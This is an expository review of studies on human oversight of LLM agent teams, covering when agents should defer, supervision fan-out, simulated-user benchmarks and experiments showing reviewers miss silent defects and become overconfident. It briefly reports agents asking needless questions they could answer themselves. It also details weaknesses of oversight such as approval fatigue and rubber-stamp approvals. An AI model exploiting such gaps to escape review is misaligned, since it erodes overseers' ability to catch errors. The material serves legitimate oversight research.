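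The rule adds the benefits as if they were independent, but in a team they overlap. Once the manager has corrected the prices, there is less left to find in the coder's work. The benefits are also hard to know in advance. Daull and colleagues suggest estimating them from past runs, but in their own system people set the triggers by hand or with simple rules. In their study, ten data scientists guided the team in hour-long sessions, and partial guidance scored better than full guidance or none. That supports limiting how often the team asks, but it doesn't test the formula for choosing when to ask.

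A good average success rate doesn't make up for poor estimates of which individual cases will succeed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark in which two systems' unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%, probably because the second system's mistakes were easier to single out.

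Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, divide up a person's attention within a single document. A language model first rates every aspect of the document, and a dispatching rule then picks a few aspects for a person to judge. The aim is to predict the final decision with the smallest squared error. The variance of that decision splits into a part that the available ratings explain and a part that they don't, so the best aspects to send are those that explain the most beyond the model's ratings. In the simplest version, the value of asking a person about aspect j is

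value_j = b_j² × Var(h_j)

where h_j is the part of the person's judgement that the model's ratings fail to predict, and b_j is how strongly that part affects the decision. Say that for price accuracy the unpredicted variance is 2 and b is 3, and for writing style they are 5 and 1. Price accuracy is worth 18 and style only 5, so the person should look at the prices even though the model is worse at predicting their opinion of the style. A constant bias doesn't count against the model at all. If it always rates one point too high, software can subtract the point.

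Tan and colleagues tried this on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, with ten aspects per paper. Human judgements on three aspects, combined with the model's ratings, predicted the average reviewer score about as well as human judgements on all ten. With ratings from GPT-5-mini, the average error was 0.475 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.481 for the full human review and about 0.70 for the model's ratings alone. Tan and colleagues used a language model to extract the human judgements from existing reviews instead of sending questions to reviewers, which they say probably makes the results look too good.

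The rule picked the same three aspects for every paper (evidence for the claims, originality and significance), so a fixed checklist would have done just as well. It never picked ethics, because fewer than 4% of the reviews discussed it and a judgement that rarely varies explains little variance. That is a serious weakness for security, where the dangerous case is usually rare. A similar rule trained on thousands of harmless emails could learn that nobody needs to check the recipients. Tan and colleagues recommend that people always review certain aspects, whatever the rule picks, and also review a random sample of cases in full.

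### How many agents one person can supervise

Researchers who study human control of robots have a simple formula for how far one person's attention stretches. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define fan-out as the number of robots a person can operate effectively at once:

fan-out = (interaction effort + neglect time) / interaction effort

Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and interaction effort is roughly how long a person takes to deal with it. If an agent works for nine minutes and then needs a three-minute check, one person could supervise (3 + 9)/3 = 4 such agents, a number called the fan-out. The fan-out would be 10 if the check took one minute, and 55 if the person clicked "approve" after ten seconds. High fan-out is therefore not evidence of good oversight, because careless approval raises it just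 as a better interface would.

*Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood) replaces the top of the fraction with activity time, which is how long a robot makes progress after a command. This changes the result if agents wait while the person checks their work. With nine minutes of work and a three-minute check, activity time is nine minutes and fan-out is three. The person still looks after four agents, but on average one of them is waiting.

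They also split interaction time into four parts: choosing which robot needs help, recalling what it was doing, working out a solution and giving the command. The first two take longer with more robots. If a one-minute check took 12 seconds longer for each additional agent, the fan-out of 10 in the earlier example would fall to between five and six.

Even the basic figures in these models tend to be too high. Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time, or how long a robot can manage alone, by letting simulated robots run until they got stuck. In practice, people stepped in sooner because they saw trouble coming or didn't trust the robot to get past small obstacles. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) separates how long a robot can manage alone from how long a person thinks it can. In its study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots one person could handle.

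A further problem is that language-model agents can need help without showing it. The simulated robots stopped when they hit a tree, so the user could see that they needed help. An agent that has read an outdated price list keeps working, and nothing on the screen shows that its useful neglect time ended when it read the list.

### What changes in a team

The schedule of Zhou and colleagues arranges all the work in a single sequence. In a team, one agent may collect prices while another collects delivery times, and a mistake about delivery doesn't affect the prices. A model that treats the two jobs as consecutive steps would overestimate the rework and might recommend too many checks. An error in either set of figures can spoil the result once the coder combines them, so a check fits naturally just before that point. However, waiting for the check could delay the coder even if only one set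 of figures needs attention.

The schedule counts a minute of an agent redoing work the same as a minute of a person checking it. That makes sense for someone who sits and waits, as the study's participants did, but fan-out assumes the person is busy with other agents in the meantime. If redone work takes none of the manager's time, the early check in the two-step plan is never worthwhile, however unreliable the agents are, because its only remaining benefit is a slightly shorter diagnosis. If redone work counts for half, the break-even point falls from 62% success per step to 50%. A manager who is waiting for the report should use a different schedule from one who has other work to do, even with the same team.

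Shared errors are harder to allow for. If three researchers each get a price wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong in about one job in a thousand, so a rule that skips the check whenever they agree looks very safe. But if they all rely on the same old price list, they could all be wrong in one job in ten. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, accuracy dropped far more when every agent received the same error than when only one did. Tan and colleagues make a similar point about AI ratings, whose errors can repeat across many cases, while one person's slips usually don't. Random full reviews help because they don't depend on the agents disagreeing or reporting doubt.

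People also miss errors when they check. In a pilot for Zhou and colleagues' experiment, participants overlooked an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. The schedule marks confirmed work as correct, so if something later looks wrong, the person starts searching after the last confirmed step and doesn't inspect the step that caused the problem. In a team, the cause may also lie in another agent's work. A second check could still catch the error, unless the reviewer misses it again for the same reason.

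None of the time-based schedules accounts for harm that nobody can undo. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding factors such as money and risk, and requiring checks before high-stakes actions regardless of the agent's estimated accuracy. If there is a 1% chance that the supplier email would go to the wrong person and a perfect check takes ten seconds, the check is worthwhile as long as a leak would be worse than losing 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, of the manager's time. If the manager would notice only 60% of wrong recipients, the threshold rises to about 28 minutes, but most leaks of company information would do far more harm than that.

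## Benchmark tests with simulated people

Zhou and colleagues recruited 48 people to supervise a simulated agent. Most benchmark studies instead use real agents and a simulated user, which is a language model or program that plays the human's part. Simulated users make comparisons much easier because they can repeat a task with the same knowledge and no memory of the last run. A real person would remember the earlier attempt, and a different person would bring different knowledge and patience. Researchers can therefore run the same task with no user, with a user who only answers questions, and with one who also approves actions, and compare the results.

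### Clarification, feedback and control

*HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes each task as a graph in which people and agents are both nodes. Each node has a role, a set of tools and a limited view of the task, and each link sets who may message, supervise or hand work to whom. In the supplier job, the manager would be linked to the orchestrator, while a compliance officer might be linked only to the mail sender.

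A person can take part through three channels, called clarification, feedback and control. They clarify by supplying missing information before an agent commits to something, give feedback by correcting a plan or draft that already exists, and exercise control by deciding whether an action goes ahead and who carries it out. For example, telling an agent not to send an email that is waiting to go is control, while complaining that the draft is too informal is feedback. An agent opens a channel by calling a tool, and the software pauses the agent until the simulated user replies.

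The benchmark defines five levels of human involvement: full automation, minimal input, equal partnership, agent-assisted work led by the person, and work the person drives throughout. Wu and colleagues tested three of them. Under full automation, all the channels are closed. In equal partnership they are open, but the user mainly responds to requests. In agent-assisted work, the user also volunteers information.

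The 397 tasks cover coding (115), telecom support (100), retail support (94), airline support (31), research proposals (30) and bargaining (27). The coding, research and bargaining tasks come from a benchmark for agent teams, and the support tasks come from one that pairs a single agent with a customer. The agents ran on five models, all well behind the best current ones: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-8B.

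Equal partnership raised first-try success by 8.4 percentage points over full automation, averaged over the models and domains. GPT-4.1 gained the most, 16.9 points, and its success on research proposals rose from 13.3% to 66.7%. Its success on airline support fell from 16.1% to 9.7%, a difference of only two tasks out of 31. The model with the second-largest gain was a smaller version of GPT-4.1. Some of the two models' advantage may come from the test setup, in which GPT-4.1 also simulated the user and judged the results.

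Some of the gain also comes from how the tasks are built. Wu and colleagues gave the user facts and requirements that the agents couldn't find elsewhere, so an agent working alone sometimes had to guess. Because customers hold key information in the support tasks, they left those tasks out of a later comparison of involvement levels. The 8.4-point gain therefore reflects both how well agents obtain missing information and how well a user corrects their mistakes.

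On 35 tasks that involved a sensitive action, equal partnership raised the share of safe runs by an average of 26.9 percentage points, and all five models improved. A run counted as safe if no protected action went ahead without approval. Under full automation, an agent has nobody to ask, so its run is safe only if it doesn't take the protected action. A simulated user who approved every request would earn the same safety score as a careful one. The result is good evidence that agents ask for approval when they can, but it provides little evidence about whether the approvals prevent harm.

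### When more involvement doesn't help

The user barely helped Llama-3.1-8B. Its average success fell by 0.2 points, and equal partnership recovered only 0.5% of the tasks it had failed alone. On coding, the user took 41.4% of the steps, but the agents delivered any relevant work on only 35.7% of tasks and solved 1.7%, the same as without help. Wu and colleagues conclude that human input can't make up for an agent that can't carry out the task.

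Claude Sonnet 4 delivered a research proposal on 86.7% of tasks, but none was good enough to pass. The simulated user, who could have improved the proposals, accounted for only 10.9% of the steps.

Wu and colleagues also tested a more active user with GPT-4.1 on coding and research. In this agent-assisted setting, the user volunteered a prepared piece of information at a fixed point in the run. Compared with equal partnership, success rose from 52.2% to 63.5% on coding and from 66.7% to 70% on research. On coding, 27 tasks that had failed now succeeded, but 13 that had succeeded now failed. On research, eight tasks switched to success and seven to failure. Wu and colleagues attribute the losses to information that came too early or distracted the agents. Each task ran only once per setting, so chance could explain some of the gains and losses.

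They then opened one channel at a time, again with GPT-4.1, to find out which kind of help matters. The first five rows of this table cover tasks that the agents failed under full automation, and give the percentage they solved with the user's help. The last row gives the percentage of safe runs.

| What the task needs from the user | Clarification only | Feedback only | Control only | All three |
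|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only the user has | 48 | 44 | 33 | 44 |
| Unstated requirements | 29 | 17 | 21 | 21 |
| Reconciling several people's wishes | 18 | 35 | 15 | 24 |
| Repeated checking of the work | 14 | 31 | 17 | 24 |
| A change of goal midway | 22 | 33 | 11 | 44 |
| Approval of a protected action | 51 | 54 | 100 | 97 |

Clarification worked best for unstated requirements, probably because feedback arrives after an agent has built something on the wrong assumption. Feedback worked best where someone had to check the work repeatedly. For protected actions, no other kind of intervention replaced control. In the supplier job, for example, correcting the old price wouldn't stop the leak.

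One channel alone did better than all three together in every row except the change of goal. Extra channels may distract the agents, but several of the gaps are tiny. The difference between 100% and 97% is a single task, and the percentages in the change-of-goal row suggest that it covers only nine failed tasks. Control alone also recovered a third of the tasks that needed facts from the user, which is odd. The user may have passed on facts while answering approval requests, or some tasks may have succeeded on a second try.

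### A smarter user and a better-informed one

A person can help a team of agents by reasoning better than they do or by knowing something they don't. Mozannar and colleagues tested the two kinds of help separately with Magentic-UI, whose interface lets a user edit the plan and help while the agents work. They used 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions can require searching the web, reading files and running code. The agents ran on GPT-4o and answered 30.3% of the questions correctly without a user.

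Both simulated users could comment on the team's plan, respond to requests for help and supply an answer if the team failed to produce one, but neither had tools. One ran on o4-mini, which is stronger at reasoning than the agents' GPT-4o, and had no extra information. With its help, the team answered 42.6% of questions correctly. The other ran on GPT-4o but had a human-written plan for solving each question. With its help, the team answered 51.9% correctly.

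The team asked for help on only 4.3% of questions with the smarter user and 10% with the better-informed one, usually once or twice. However, the better-informed user also supplied the final answer itself on 18% of the questions. That is about 29 questions, compared with a total gain over working alone of about 35. The human-written plans often contained the correct answer. Mozannar and colleagues instructed the user to give only indirect guidance, but the user still revealed the answer in 6% of the cases where the team gave its own final answer. It's therefore unclear how much of the gain came from the team doing better work.

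A better model in the team might have helped almost as much as the smarter user did. With o4-mini powering the agents and no user, Magentic-UI scored 42.5% on GAIA's separate test questions, though this is only a rough comparison because the two sets of questions differ. A better model can't as easily replace a user who has better information. If the manager knows that her company has already ruled out supplier B, for example, a stronger model can't find that out from the web.

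Mozannar and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real users can step in at any time, not only when the team asks. This assumes that unrequested help never makes the result worse. The 13 tasks that failed in HAS-Bench because of volunteered information are a reason to doubt that assumption.

### Training agents to defer

Magentic-UI's orchestrator follows a written instruction about when to ask for help. *Adaptive Collaboration with Humans* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes HILA, a system that instead trains agents to decide for themselves when to ask. Three agents work on the same problem for three rounds. In each round, every agent can copy another agent's answer, write a new one or defer to an expert, whose answer then replaces the agent's own. In most of the experiments, the agents are small open models and a GPT model plays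 the expert. The problems are mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions, and the agents have no external tools.

The training reward depends on whether the resulting answer is correct and on what it cost to get:

- Copying: R = correct
- Writing a new answer: R = correct − C_create
- Deferring: R = correct − C_defer

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, and C_defer is larger than C_create. Suppose the expert is right 90% of the time, and the penalty is 0.3 for deferring and 0.1 for writing. Deferring has an expected reward of 0.6. Copying is better than deferring if the other agent's answer has more than a 60% chance of being right, and writing is better than deferring if the new answer has more than a 70% chance. The training compares the rewards of the actions available in the same situation and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. It also teaches the agents to reproduce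 the expert's worked solutions.

On AMC, a set of mathematics contest problems, the agents deferred in 24% of their decisions before training and solved 33.3% of the problems. Training them only on when to defer cut deferrals to 20% and left accuracy roughly unchanged at 32.5%. Adding the expert's solutions to the training cut deferrals to 12% and raised accuracy to 35.8%.

The best team without an expert solved 20.5%, so most of HILA's lead existed before training and came from having a stronger model to ask. With GPT-3.5 as the expert, the untrained system solved 17.5%.

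Llama failed in HAS-Bench, but a model of the same size from the same family benefited greatly from deferring to an expert in HILA's main experiments. This is probably because the expert's answer replaced the agent's in HILA, while in HAS-Bench the agent had to understand the user's reply and then act on it over further steps.

Yang and colleagues also ran a smaller test with 20 PhD students from technical fields. The students wrote out solutions in advance, and the system retrieved one whenever an agent deferred. HILA solved 61.7% of the AMC problems with the students as experts and 33.3% with GPT-4o as the expert. The students' advantage over GPT-4o was smaller on general-knowledge questions (75.3% against 67.3%) and tiny on school arithmetic (78.7% against 77.3%).

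On their own, however, the students solved 97.5% of the AMC problems, far more than the team that could call on them. One explanation is that the agents often didn't defer when they should have. But the team still solved only 65.8% when every agent received a student's full solution at the start and could later defer to GPT-4o, so the agents must have dropped many correct solutions during the discussion. A short hint from a student helped even less, and the team solved only 34.2%. These results support the earlier concern about correcting a team by typing into its discussion.

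### Replaying a run with and without the intervention

An agent that fails once may succeed on the next attempt without any help. A test that only counts recovered failures gives the user credit for that luck. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, remove it by restoring a failed run to the moment before a chosen step and continuing it in two ways. In one version, the agent's action gives way to a replacement proposed by a supervisor. In the other, which serves as a placebo, the agent's original action runs again. The same agent then finishes the job alone, five times in each version. The intervention's score is

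causal repair = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action

The tasks take place in a simulated back office for an online shop, where an agent issues refunds, handles product recalls and corrects stock records. Because the simulation always responds to an action in the same way, the software can restore its state exactly, which AGDebugger could not do on the live web. Each run involves one agent instead of a team, and all the supervisors are models.

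In one run, the agent calculated compensation for late deliveries but sent the customer an incomplete email. Several supervisors replaced the email at step 43, and all five continuations succeeded, compared with one of five with the original email, for a score of +80 points. Another supervisor intervened one step too early, changing a refund at step 42. None of the continuations after this change succeeded, compared with three of five after the original action, for a score of −60 points.

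When Canale and Soulis ran their placebo, replaying the agent's own action at a randomly chosen step, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded without any correction. HAS-Bench's recovery rates have no such control, so they probably include some tasks that would have succeeded on any second attempt.

Canale and Soulis tested supervisors in two situations. In the first, the supervisor sees a whole run, knows that it failed and picks one action to replace. Across 62 failures, Grok 4.7 scored highest of 13 models, at +51.3 points, though the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them. In the second, the supervisor watches a run unfold and sees each irreversible action just before it happens. It can replace one action per run, and it doesn't know whether the run will fail. Five models supervised the same 62 failures this way, mixed with 25 runs that would have succeeded.

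GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 when diagnosing failures afterwards but only +30.6 when supervising the same runs live. When supervising, it tended to step in early and have the agent read a document or an order, but the agent could still make the same mistake afterwards. The other three models tested both ways showed no clear gap, so the difference may be specific to this model. The result is still a good reason not to choose a live reviewer, human or model, just because they write good incident reports.

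The live supervisors intervened in nearly all the failing runs and in one to eight of the 25 successful ones. Those false alarms barely affected the outcomes, but 71% of the runs in this test were heading for failure. If failures were as rare as the dangerous actions in the earlier example of 1,000, most interventions would be false alarms, and false alarms matter more when a person has to deal with each one.

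### Needless questions

Agents also take up people's attention by asking questions they could answer themselves. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) gave single agents short requests, such as "Ship the Sam draft now", with a list of three items. The agent could either act or ask one question. Each request appeared twice in the same words, once with a list that made its meaning clear and once with a list that made it ambiguous. A rule-based overseer, which was given the right item, judged whether a question was needless, and its judgments closely matched those of human annotators.

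Four small open models asked needless questions on 82–93% of the clear requests, and a fifth, Phi-4, did so on 36%. Zavattari and colleagues selected these five from 13 model families because they needed models that sometimes asked needlessly and sometimes acted. Many of the excluded models either always asked or never did. The figures therefore show how bad the problem can get, but they don't estimate how often agents in general ask needlessly.

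Better recognition of ambiguity may not stop agents from asking needless questions. In the four models with the highest rates, Zavattari and colleagues found from the internal activations that the model had classified the request as clear, even when it went on to ask. On one of these models, Qwen2.5-3B, an instruction not to ask unnecessary questions slightly increased the number of times the overseer had to intervene. Adjusting the activations when a needless question was about to appear cut total failures by 74% to 83% across three test runs, although the agent acted on an ambiguous request without asking in a few more cases.

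### Users who never tire

If an agent asks 85 needless questions in a day and each takes 20 seconds to answer, the user loses almost half an hour. A simulated user answers the 85th question as carefully as the first, but a real person might by then have approval fatigue, which none of these tests would detect. HAS-Bench counts the user's steps and HILA penalizes deferring, but neither accounts for answers getting worse as the number of questions grows. The students in HILA's test didn't face this pressure either, because they had written their solutions beforehand and never had to read a trace or respond to an interruption.

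How a simulated user behaves can affect agents' success more than whether there is one. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4.1's agents three users in each domain, who had the same information and permissions but dealt with the agents differently. Success varied between users by 63 points in bargaining, 33 in research and 22 in coding, but by less than 7 in customer support. Outside customer support, these differences are larger than the average benefit of having a user. A benchmark score is therefore a good guide to real use only if the simulated user behaves like the people who will supervise the agents.

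Mozannar and colleagues also watched 12 real people use Magentic-UI, and some behaved differently from a diligent simulated user. One noticed that the agents were taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website but trusted the result anyway. Another saw that one of six recipes was missing and considered five good enough. Several checked the work only if something in the result looked wrong, which would not have exposed the old price in the supplier report. Researchers could program a simulated user to skim or to accept doubtful results, much as Turan assumed a fatigue curve, but they would need to know how often real reviewers do these things to make it realistic.

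## Experiments on whether people find errors in agents' work

People miss many errors in agents' work, even in experiments where finding errors is their only task. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies using Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who already knew something about agents. Magentic-UI runs a team of agents but shows the user a single trace, so the studies test how well people check the team's combined work, not the messages between agents.

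In the first study, people gave the agents three jobs at once: add a pizza to an online cart, list all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. (Mozannar and colleagues' observations of 12 users come from the same sessions.) Of the 31 attempts that didn't run out of time or hit technical faults, 16 ended in a wrong result, including 10 of the 12 aquarium calculations. In the most common aquarium error, which occurred in six runs, the agents couldn't find a youth price and estimated it instead. Three of the six people noticed, but none of the three got the right total.

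People wouldn't have caught every error by reading the trace more carefully. One person added garlic puffs and fries to the pizza order. The log listed three items as added and the person believed it, but the cart contained only two. The person had to look at the cart to catch that error.

The trace often does contain a clue. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 72% of failed runs contained something that contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. A person could have acted on the clue, but would have had to find it among a lot of irrelevant material. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) marked the steps someone would need to see to verify the answer in 96 runs by single web agents. The average run had about 12 steps, only three of which were needed for verification.

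### Three ways to summarise a run

One possible remedy is to summarise the trace. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed people a question, the agents' finished answer and one of three types of summary, each linked to annotated screenshots. The flowchart showed the agents' main actions as connected boxes. The citation design was a short written justification with links to the evidence. The specification was a checklist of requirements for the answer, followed by the agents' assumptions. For a question about the price of museum membership, one assumption was that the family didn't want to bring guests. People could also open the full trace at any time.

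| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The catch rates correspond to 9, 12 and 15 wrong answers caught out of 23. Each design also had its own three questions, so the errors in the specification's questions may have been easier to spot. People also spent a third longer on those questions. The ranking was a reasonable basis for choosing which design to develop further, but it doesn't show that the specification works better.

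Half of the 12 said they accepted a wrong answer because the agents' process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A reasonable process is weak evidence that the answer is right, because agents can follow a sensible plan and still misread a page or forget a filter. A box in a flowchart can show that the agents looked up reviews of a hiking trail, but not whether they understood them. Others were reassured just because each claim had supporting evidence, and some of them hadn't opened all the screenshots.

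Because the specification left out the process, several people found it hard to connect to what the agents had done. They went back to the full trace eight times when using it, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citation design. Eight of the participants ranked the displays by how well they supported checking, and the original trace came first on average, although it came last in the whole group's ranking of overall preference.

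### A quicker check with the same misses

The third study tested an interface that combined the specification with the trace. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the person to the steps and screenshots behind it. Twelve new people each judged eight finished answers, four with this interface and four with the standard one. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had a soft limit of five minutes per answer.

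Participants judged 37 of the 48 answers correctly (77.1%) with the new interface and 35 (72.9%) with the old one. Based on the published averages, they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the two extra correct judgements came from rejecting fewer right answers.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report their results as effect sizes, which compare a difference with how much the measurements vary. Their measure, Hedges' g, is

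g = J × (M_new − M_old) / s

where the two Ms are averages, s is the typical spread around them (the standard deviation), and J is a correction for small samples. People who caught a wrong answer took 229.6 seconds on average with the new interface and 270.8 with the old. The spread was about 61.7 seconds and J was about 0.97, so g = 0.97 × (−41.2) / 61.7, or about −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one, so this is a medium reduction in time. The effect on accuracy was 0.18, which is below the threshold for small.

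The largest effect was that people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it with the new interface. Their confidence averaged 4.82 out of 7, compared with 3.64 with the old interface, an effect size of 0.85. The new interface may have contributed by putting a green check mark next to each requirement that the agents had recorded as met, even when they were wrong. Many people also concentrated on parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

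All of these estimates are imprecise. For accuracy, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well) runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the new interface could have made people moderately worse or much better. The interval for the time taken to find an error is −1.54 to 0.12, which includes zero, and the interval for confidence in wrong answers is 0.01 to 1.88, which only just excludes it. The intervals for time and confidence are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats several judgements by one person as if they came from different people.

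Twelve participants are enough to reveal a problem but too few to establish how common it is. If one user in five tends to trust a reasonable-looking process, a group of 12 has a 93% chance (1 − 0.8^12) of including at least one such user. In 24 judgements of wrong answers, participants caught 13. Even if those judgements were independent, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 72%. All the participants worked for one company, and several said they would check less carefully in everyday life.

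### Defects that pass the tests

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three meanings of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked, which the researchers measured by asking them to rate their confidence and thoroughness. Behavioural oversight is what people visibly do to check, such as reading code, running tests or questioning the agent. Effective oversight is whether they find the error and fix it. If the manager in the supplier job checks the report line by line and confidently sends it off with the old price still in it, she has shown perceived and behavioural oversight but not effective oversight.

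To measure all three, Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people six short Python tasks each, with a single coding agent writing the code. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and had a silent defect in two others, meaning an error that the required automatic checks didn't detect. In the remaining two, it had a visible failure, which made the checks fail and came with a comment explaining the problem. The researchers warned people in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. People did the tasks in two rounds of three, with one task of each type per round, and after the first round they saw how their solutions had done.

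People fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). They had little idea when they had failed. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was at most 0.3 points higher in tasks where they had fixed the defect. A company that rechecked only the work its reviewers said they were unsure about would therefore have missed most of these failures.

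People's ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more useful, but only for comparing one person's tasks with each other. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on the task where they fixed the defect. Time was a stronger signal, as people spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on the others, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing on the tasks where they succeeded (62% against 43%), probably because they were reading or thinking. Counting clicks and keystrokes would therefore be a poor way to measure how well someone is reviewing, and eye movements and heart rate were no better.

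### From checking to fixing

Most failures happened after people had started to check. In one task, the agent wrote code to add up a gym member's bill from approved charges, refunds and cancellations. The code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal this. A test with a $50 charge and a $50 refund would, because the code would return $50 instead of $0. The person then had to notice that $50 was wrong, correct the code and test it again.

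Dissanayake and colleagues traced every silent-defect task through these stages.

| Stage reached | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked beyond the required tests | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it | 10 | 18 |

Nearly everyone did some extra checking in both rounds, so the improvement didn't come from more people checking. In the second round, people's checks were more specific and they understood the results better. Four of the 15 people who had evidence of the defect in front of them in the first round didn't recognise it, compared with one of 20 in the second.

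The feedback between rounds may explain part of this. After failing a task, one participant concluded that the questions might contain a trap and checked more thoroughly from then on. Few people at work expect a trap, so the first-round rate is probably the better guide to ordinary use. That rate could still be too high, since people in an experiment know that someone is watching. It could also be too low, since some participants admitted that the low stakes made them careless.

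The fix rate also depended heavily on the defect. People fixed the billing defect in 9 of 12 tasks, but only one in 12 fixed a defect that merged back-to-back gym classes into a single booking. Average confidence was above 4 out of 5 for both. The overall rate of 39% is for these six defects and would change with a different set. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, although those groups had only seven and six members. How often people used AI agents made no difference.

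### The effect of a visible failure

Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that people check an agent's next piece of work more carefully after a visible failure, and that a single success may be enough to make them relax. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. When the researchers randomly shuffled the participants between the two groups, a gap this large arose 4.6% of the time.

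This evidence is thin, partly because the 11 tasks came from only six people. People who met the silent defect before the visible failure in a round fixed it in 14 of 36 cases (39%). If alertness had simply worn off, the six should have fallen back to roughly that rate, not to 9%. Something else probably lowered their result, such as chance or weaker programming skills. Differences between the tasks are a less likely explanation, because the gap remained after adjusting for task difficulty.

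The counts are also slightly inconsistent. The overall figures imply 14 fixes after a visible failure, but the two groups add up to 13. One more fix in the group of six would double its rate to 18%. Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive, and designing a schedule of warnings around it would be premature.

### Checking a team's verdicts and plans

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked assessments of teaching videos made jointly by three agents. The researchers had planted errors among the correct assessments. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They were better at spotting things the agents had wrongly reported (51%) than things the agents had missed (40%), probably because an omission leaves no statement to question. At these rates, if 10 of 100 assessments were wrong, experts would raise about four justified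 objections and nine mistaken ones.

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* studies people correcting a team of agents before it finishes. Thirteen frequent users of language models from an industrial research lab worked with a planner and four agents specialised in code, mathematics, web search and everyday reasoning. Each person got eight questions, such as how far apart two basketball players were born, along with a plan that could contain errors. They had to repair the plan, run it and submit an answer. They could also run single steps and read each agent's results.

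Participants answered four questions with basic tools, which let them edit individual steps or send the planner comments on the whole plan. For the other four, they could also split and merge steps and comment on one part of the plan. They got 37 of 52 answers right (71%) with the basic tools and 33 of 52 (63%) with the additional ones. The study had too few participants for this difference to show that the basic tools are better.

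The conference summary of *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* concludes that people can effectively supervise a team's plan instead of only verifying its final output. The experiment doesn't compare the two approaches, because people could inspect and edit the plan in both versions. It does show that people can repair many faulty plans and that they like to do so early, as 10 of the 13 participants went through the plan before running anything.

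A good plan did not guarantee a right answer. With the basic tools, the finished plans scored 2.9 out of 3 for containing the necessary steps, yet 29% of the answers were wrong. Agents can make a mistake while carrying out a good step, as with the old price in the supplier job.

The planner could also spoil a correct repair. In a separate test without people, it received written instructions for repairing faulty plans for mathematics problems. When it rewrote the whole plan, 84% of the repaired plans produced the right answer. When it was given only the faulty part to rewrite, the figure was 54.5%, even counting only repairs that fitted back into the plan. People in the study, however, worried that a full rewrite would break the parts that already worked, and one compared it to "rolling a dice". With either method, people have to check the plan again afterwards.

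Participants checked less carefully as the session went on. Early on, they often recalculated numbers or read the agents' intermediate results, but later they tended to accept anything that looked plausible. Sessions lasted between 70 minutes and nearly three hours, so tiredness is a likely cause. The paper reports that trust rose from 3.6 to 5.5 out of 7 during the study. That comparison is doubtful, because the first figure is for trust in language models' answers in general and the second is for trust in the tools for splitting and merging steps.

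### Keeping up with several agents

Someone who supervises several agents also has to notice which one needs attention. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested *ParallelPilot*, a tool for developers who run several coding agents at once. The agents don't message each other, so the developer coordinates them. ParallelPilot suggests which tasks can run in parallel, keeps a record of each agent's work and flags agents that have finished, got stuck or asked a question.

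Sixteen developers each worked on two small software projects, one with ParallelPilot and one without, and had 20 minutes to complete six tasks in each. They completed 5.7 tasks on average with ParallelPilot and 4.2 without it, and their rate of work rose by 63%. At the busiest point they had 3.3 agents running, up from 2.3 without it. They rated how well they noticed that an agent had finished or needed them at 6.2 out of 7 with ParallelPilot and 3.6 without it.

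The participants reported little change in their ability to correct the agents. Their ratings of how successfully they redirected an agent went from 3.9 to 4.1, and their ratings of control went from 3.9 to 4.3. Both differences were small enough to be due to chance. Nine of the 16 participants saw no difference between the setups in how easy it was to verify the agents' output.

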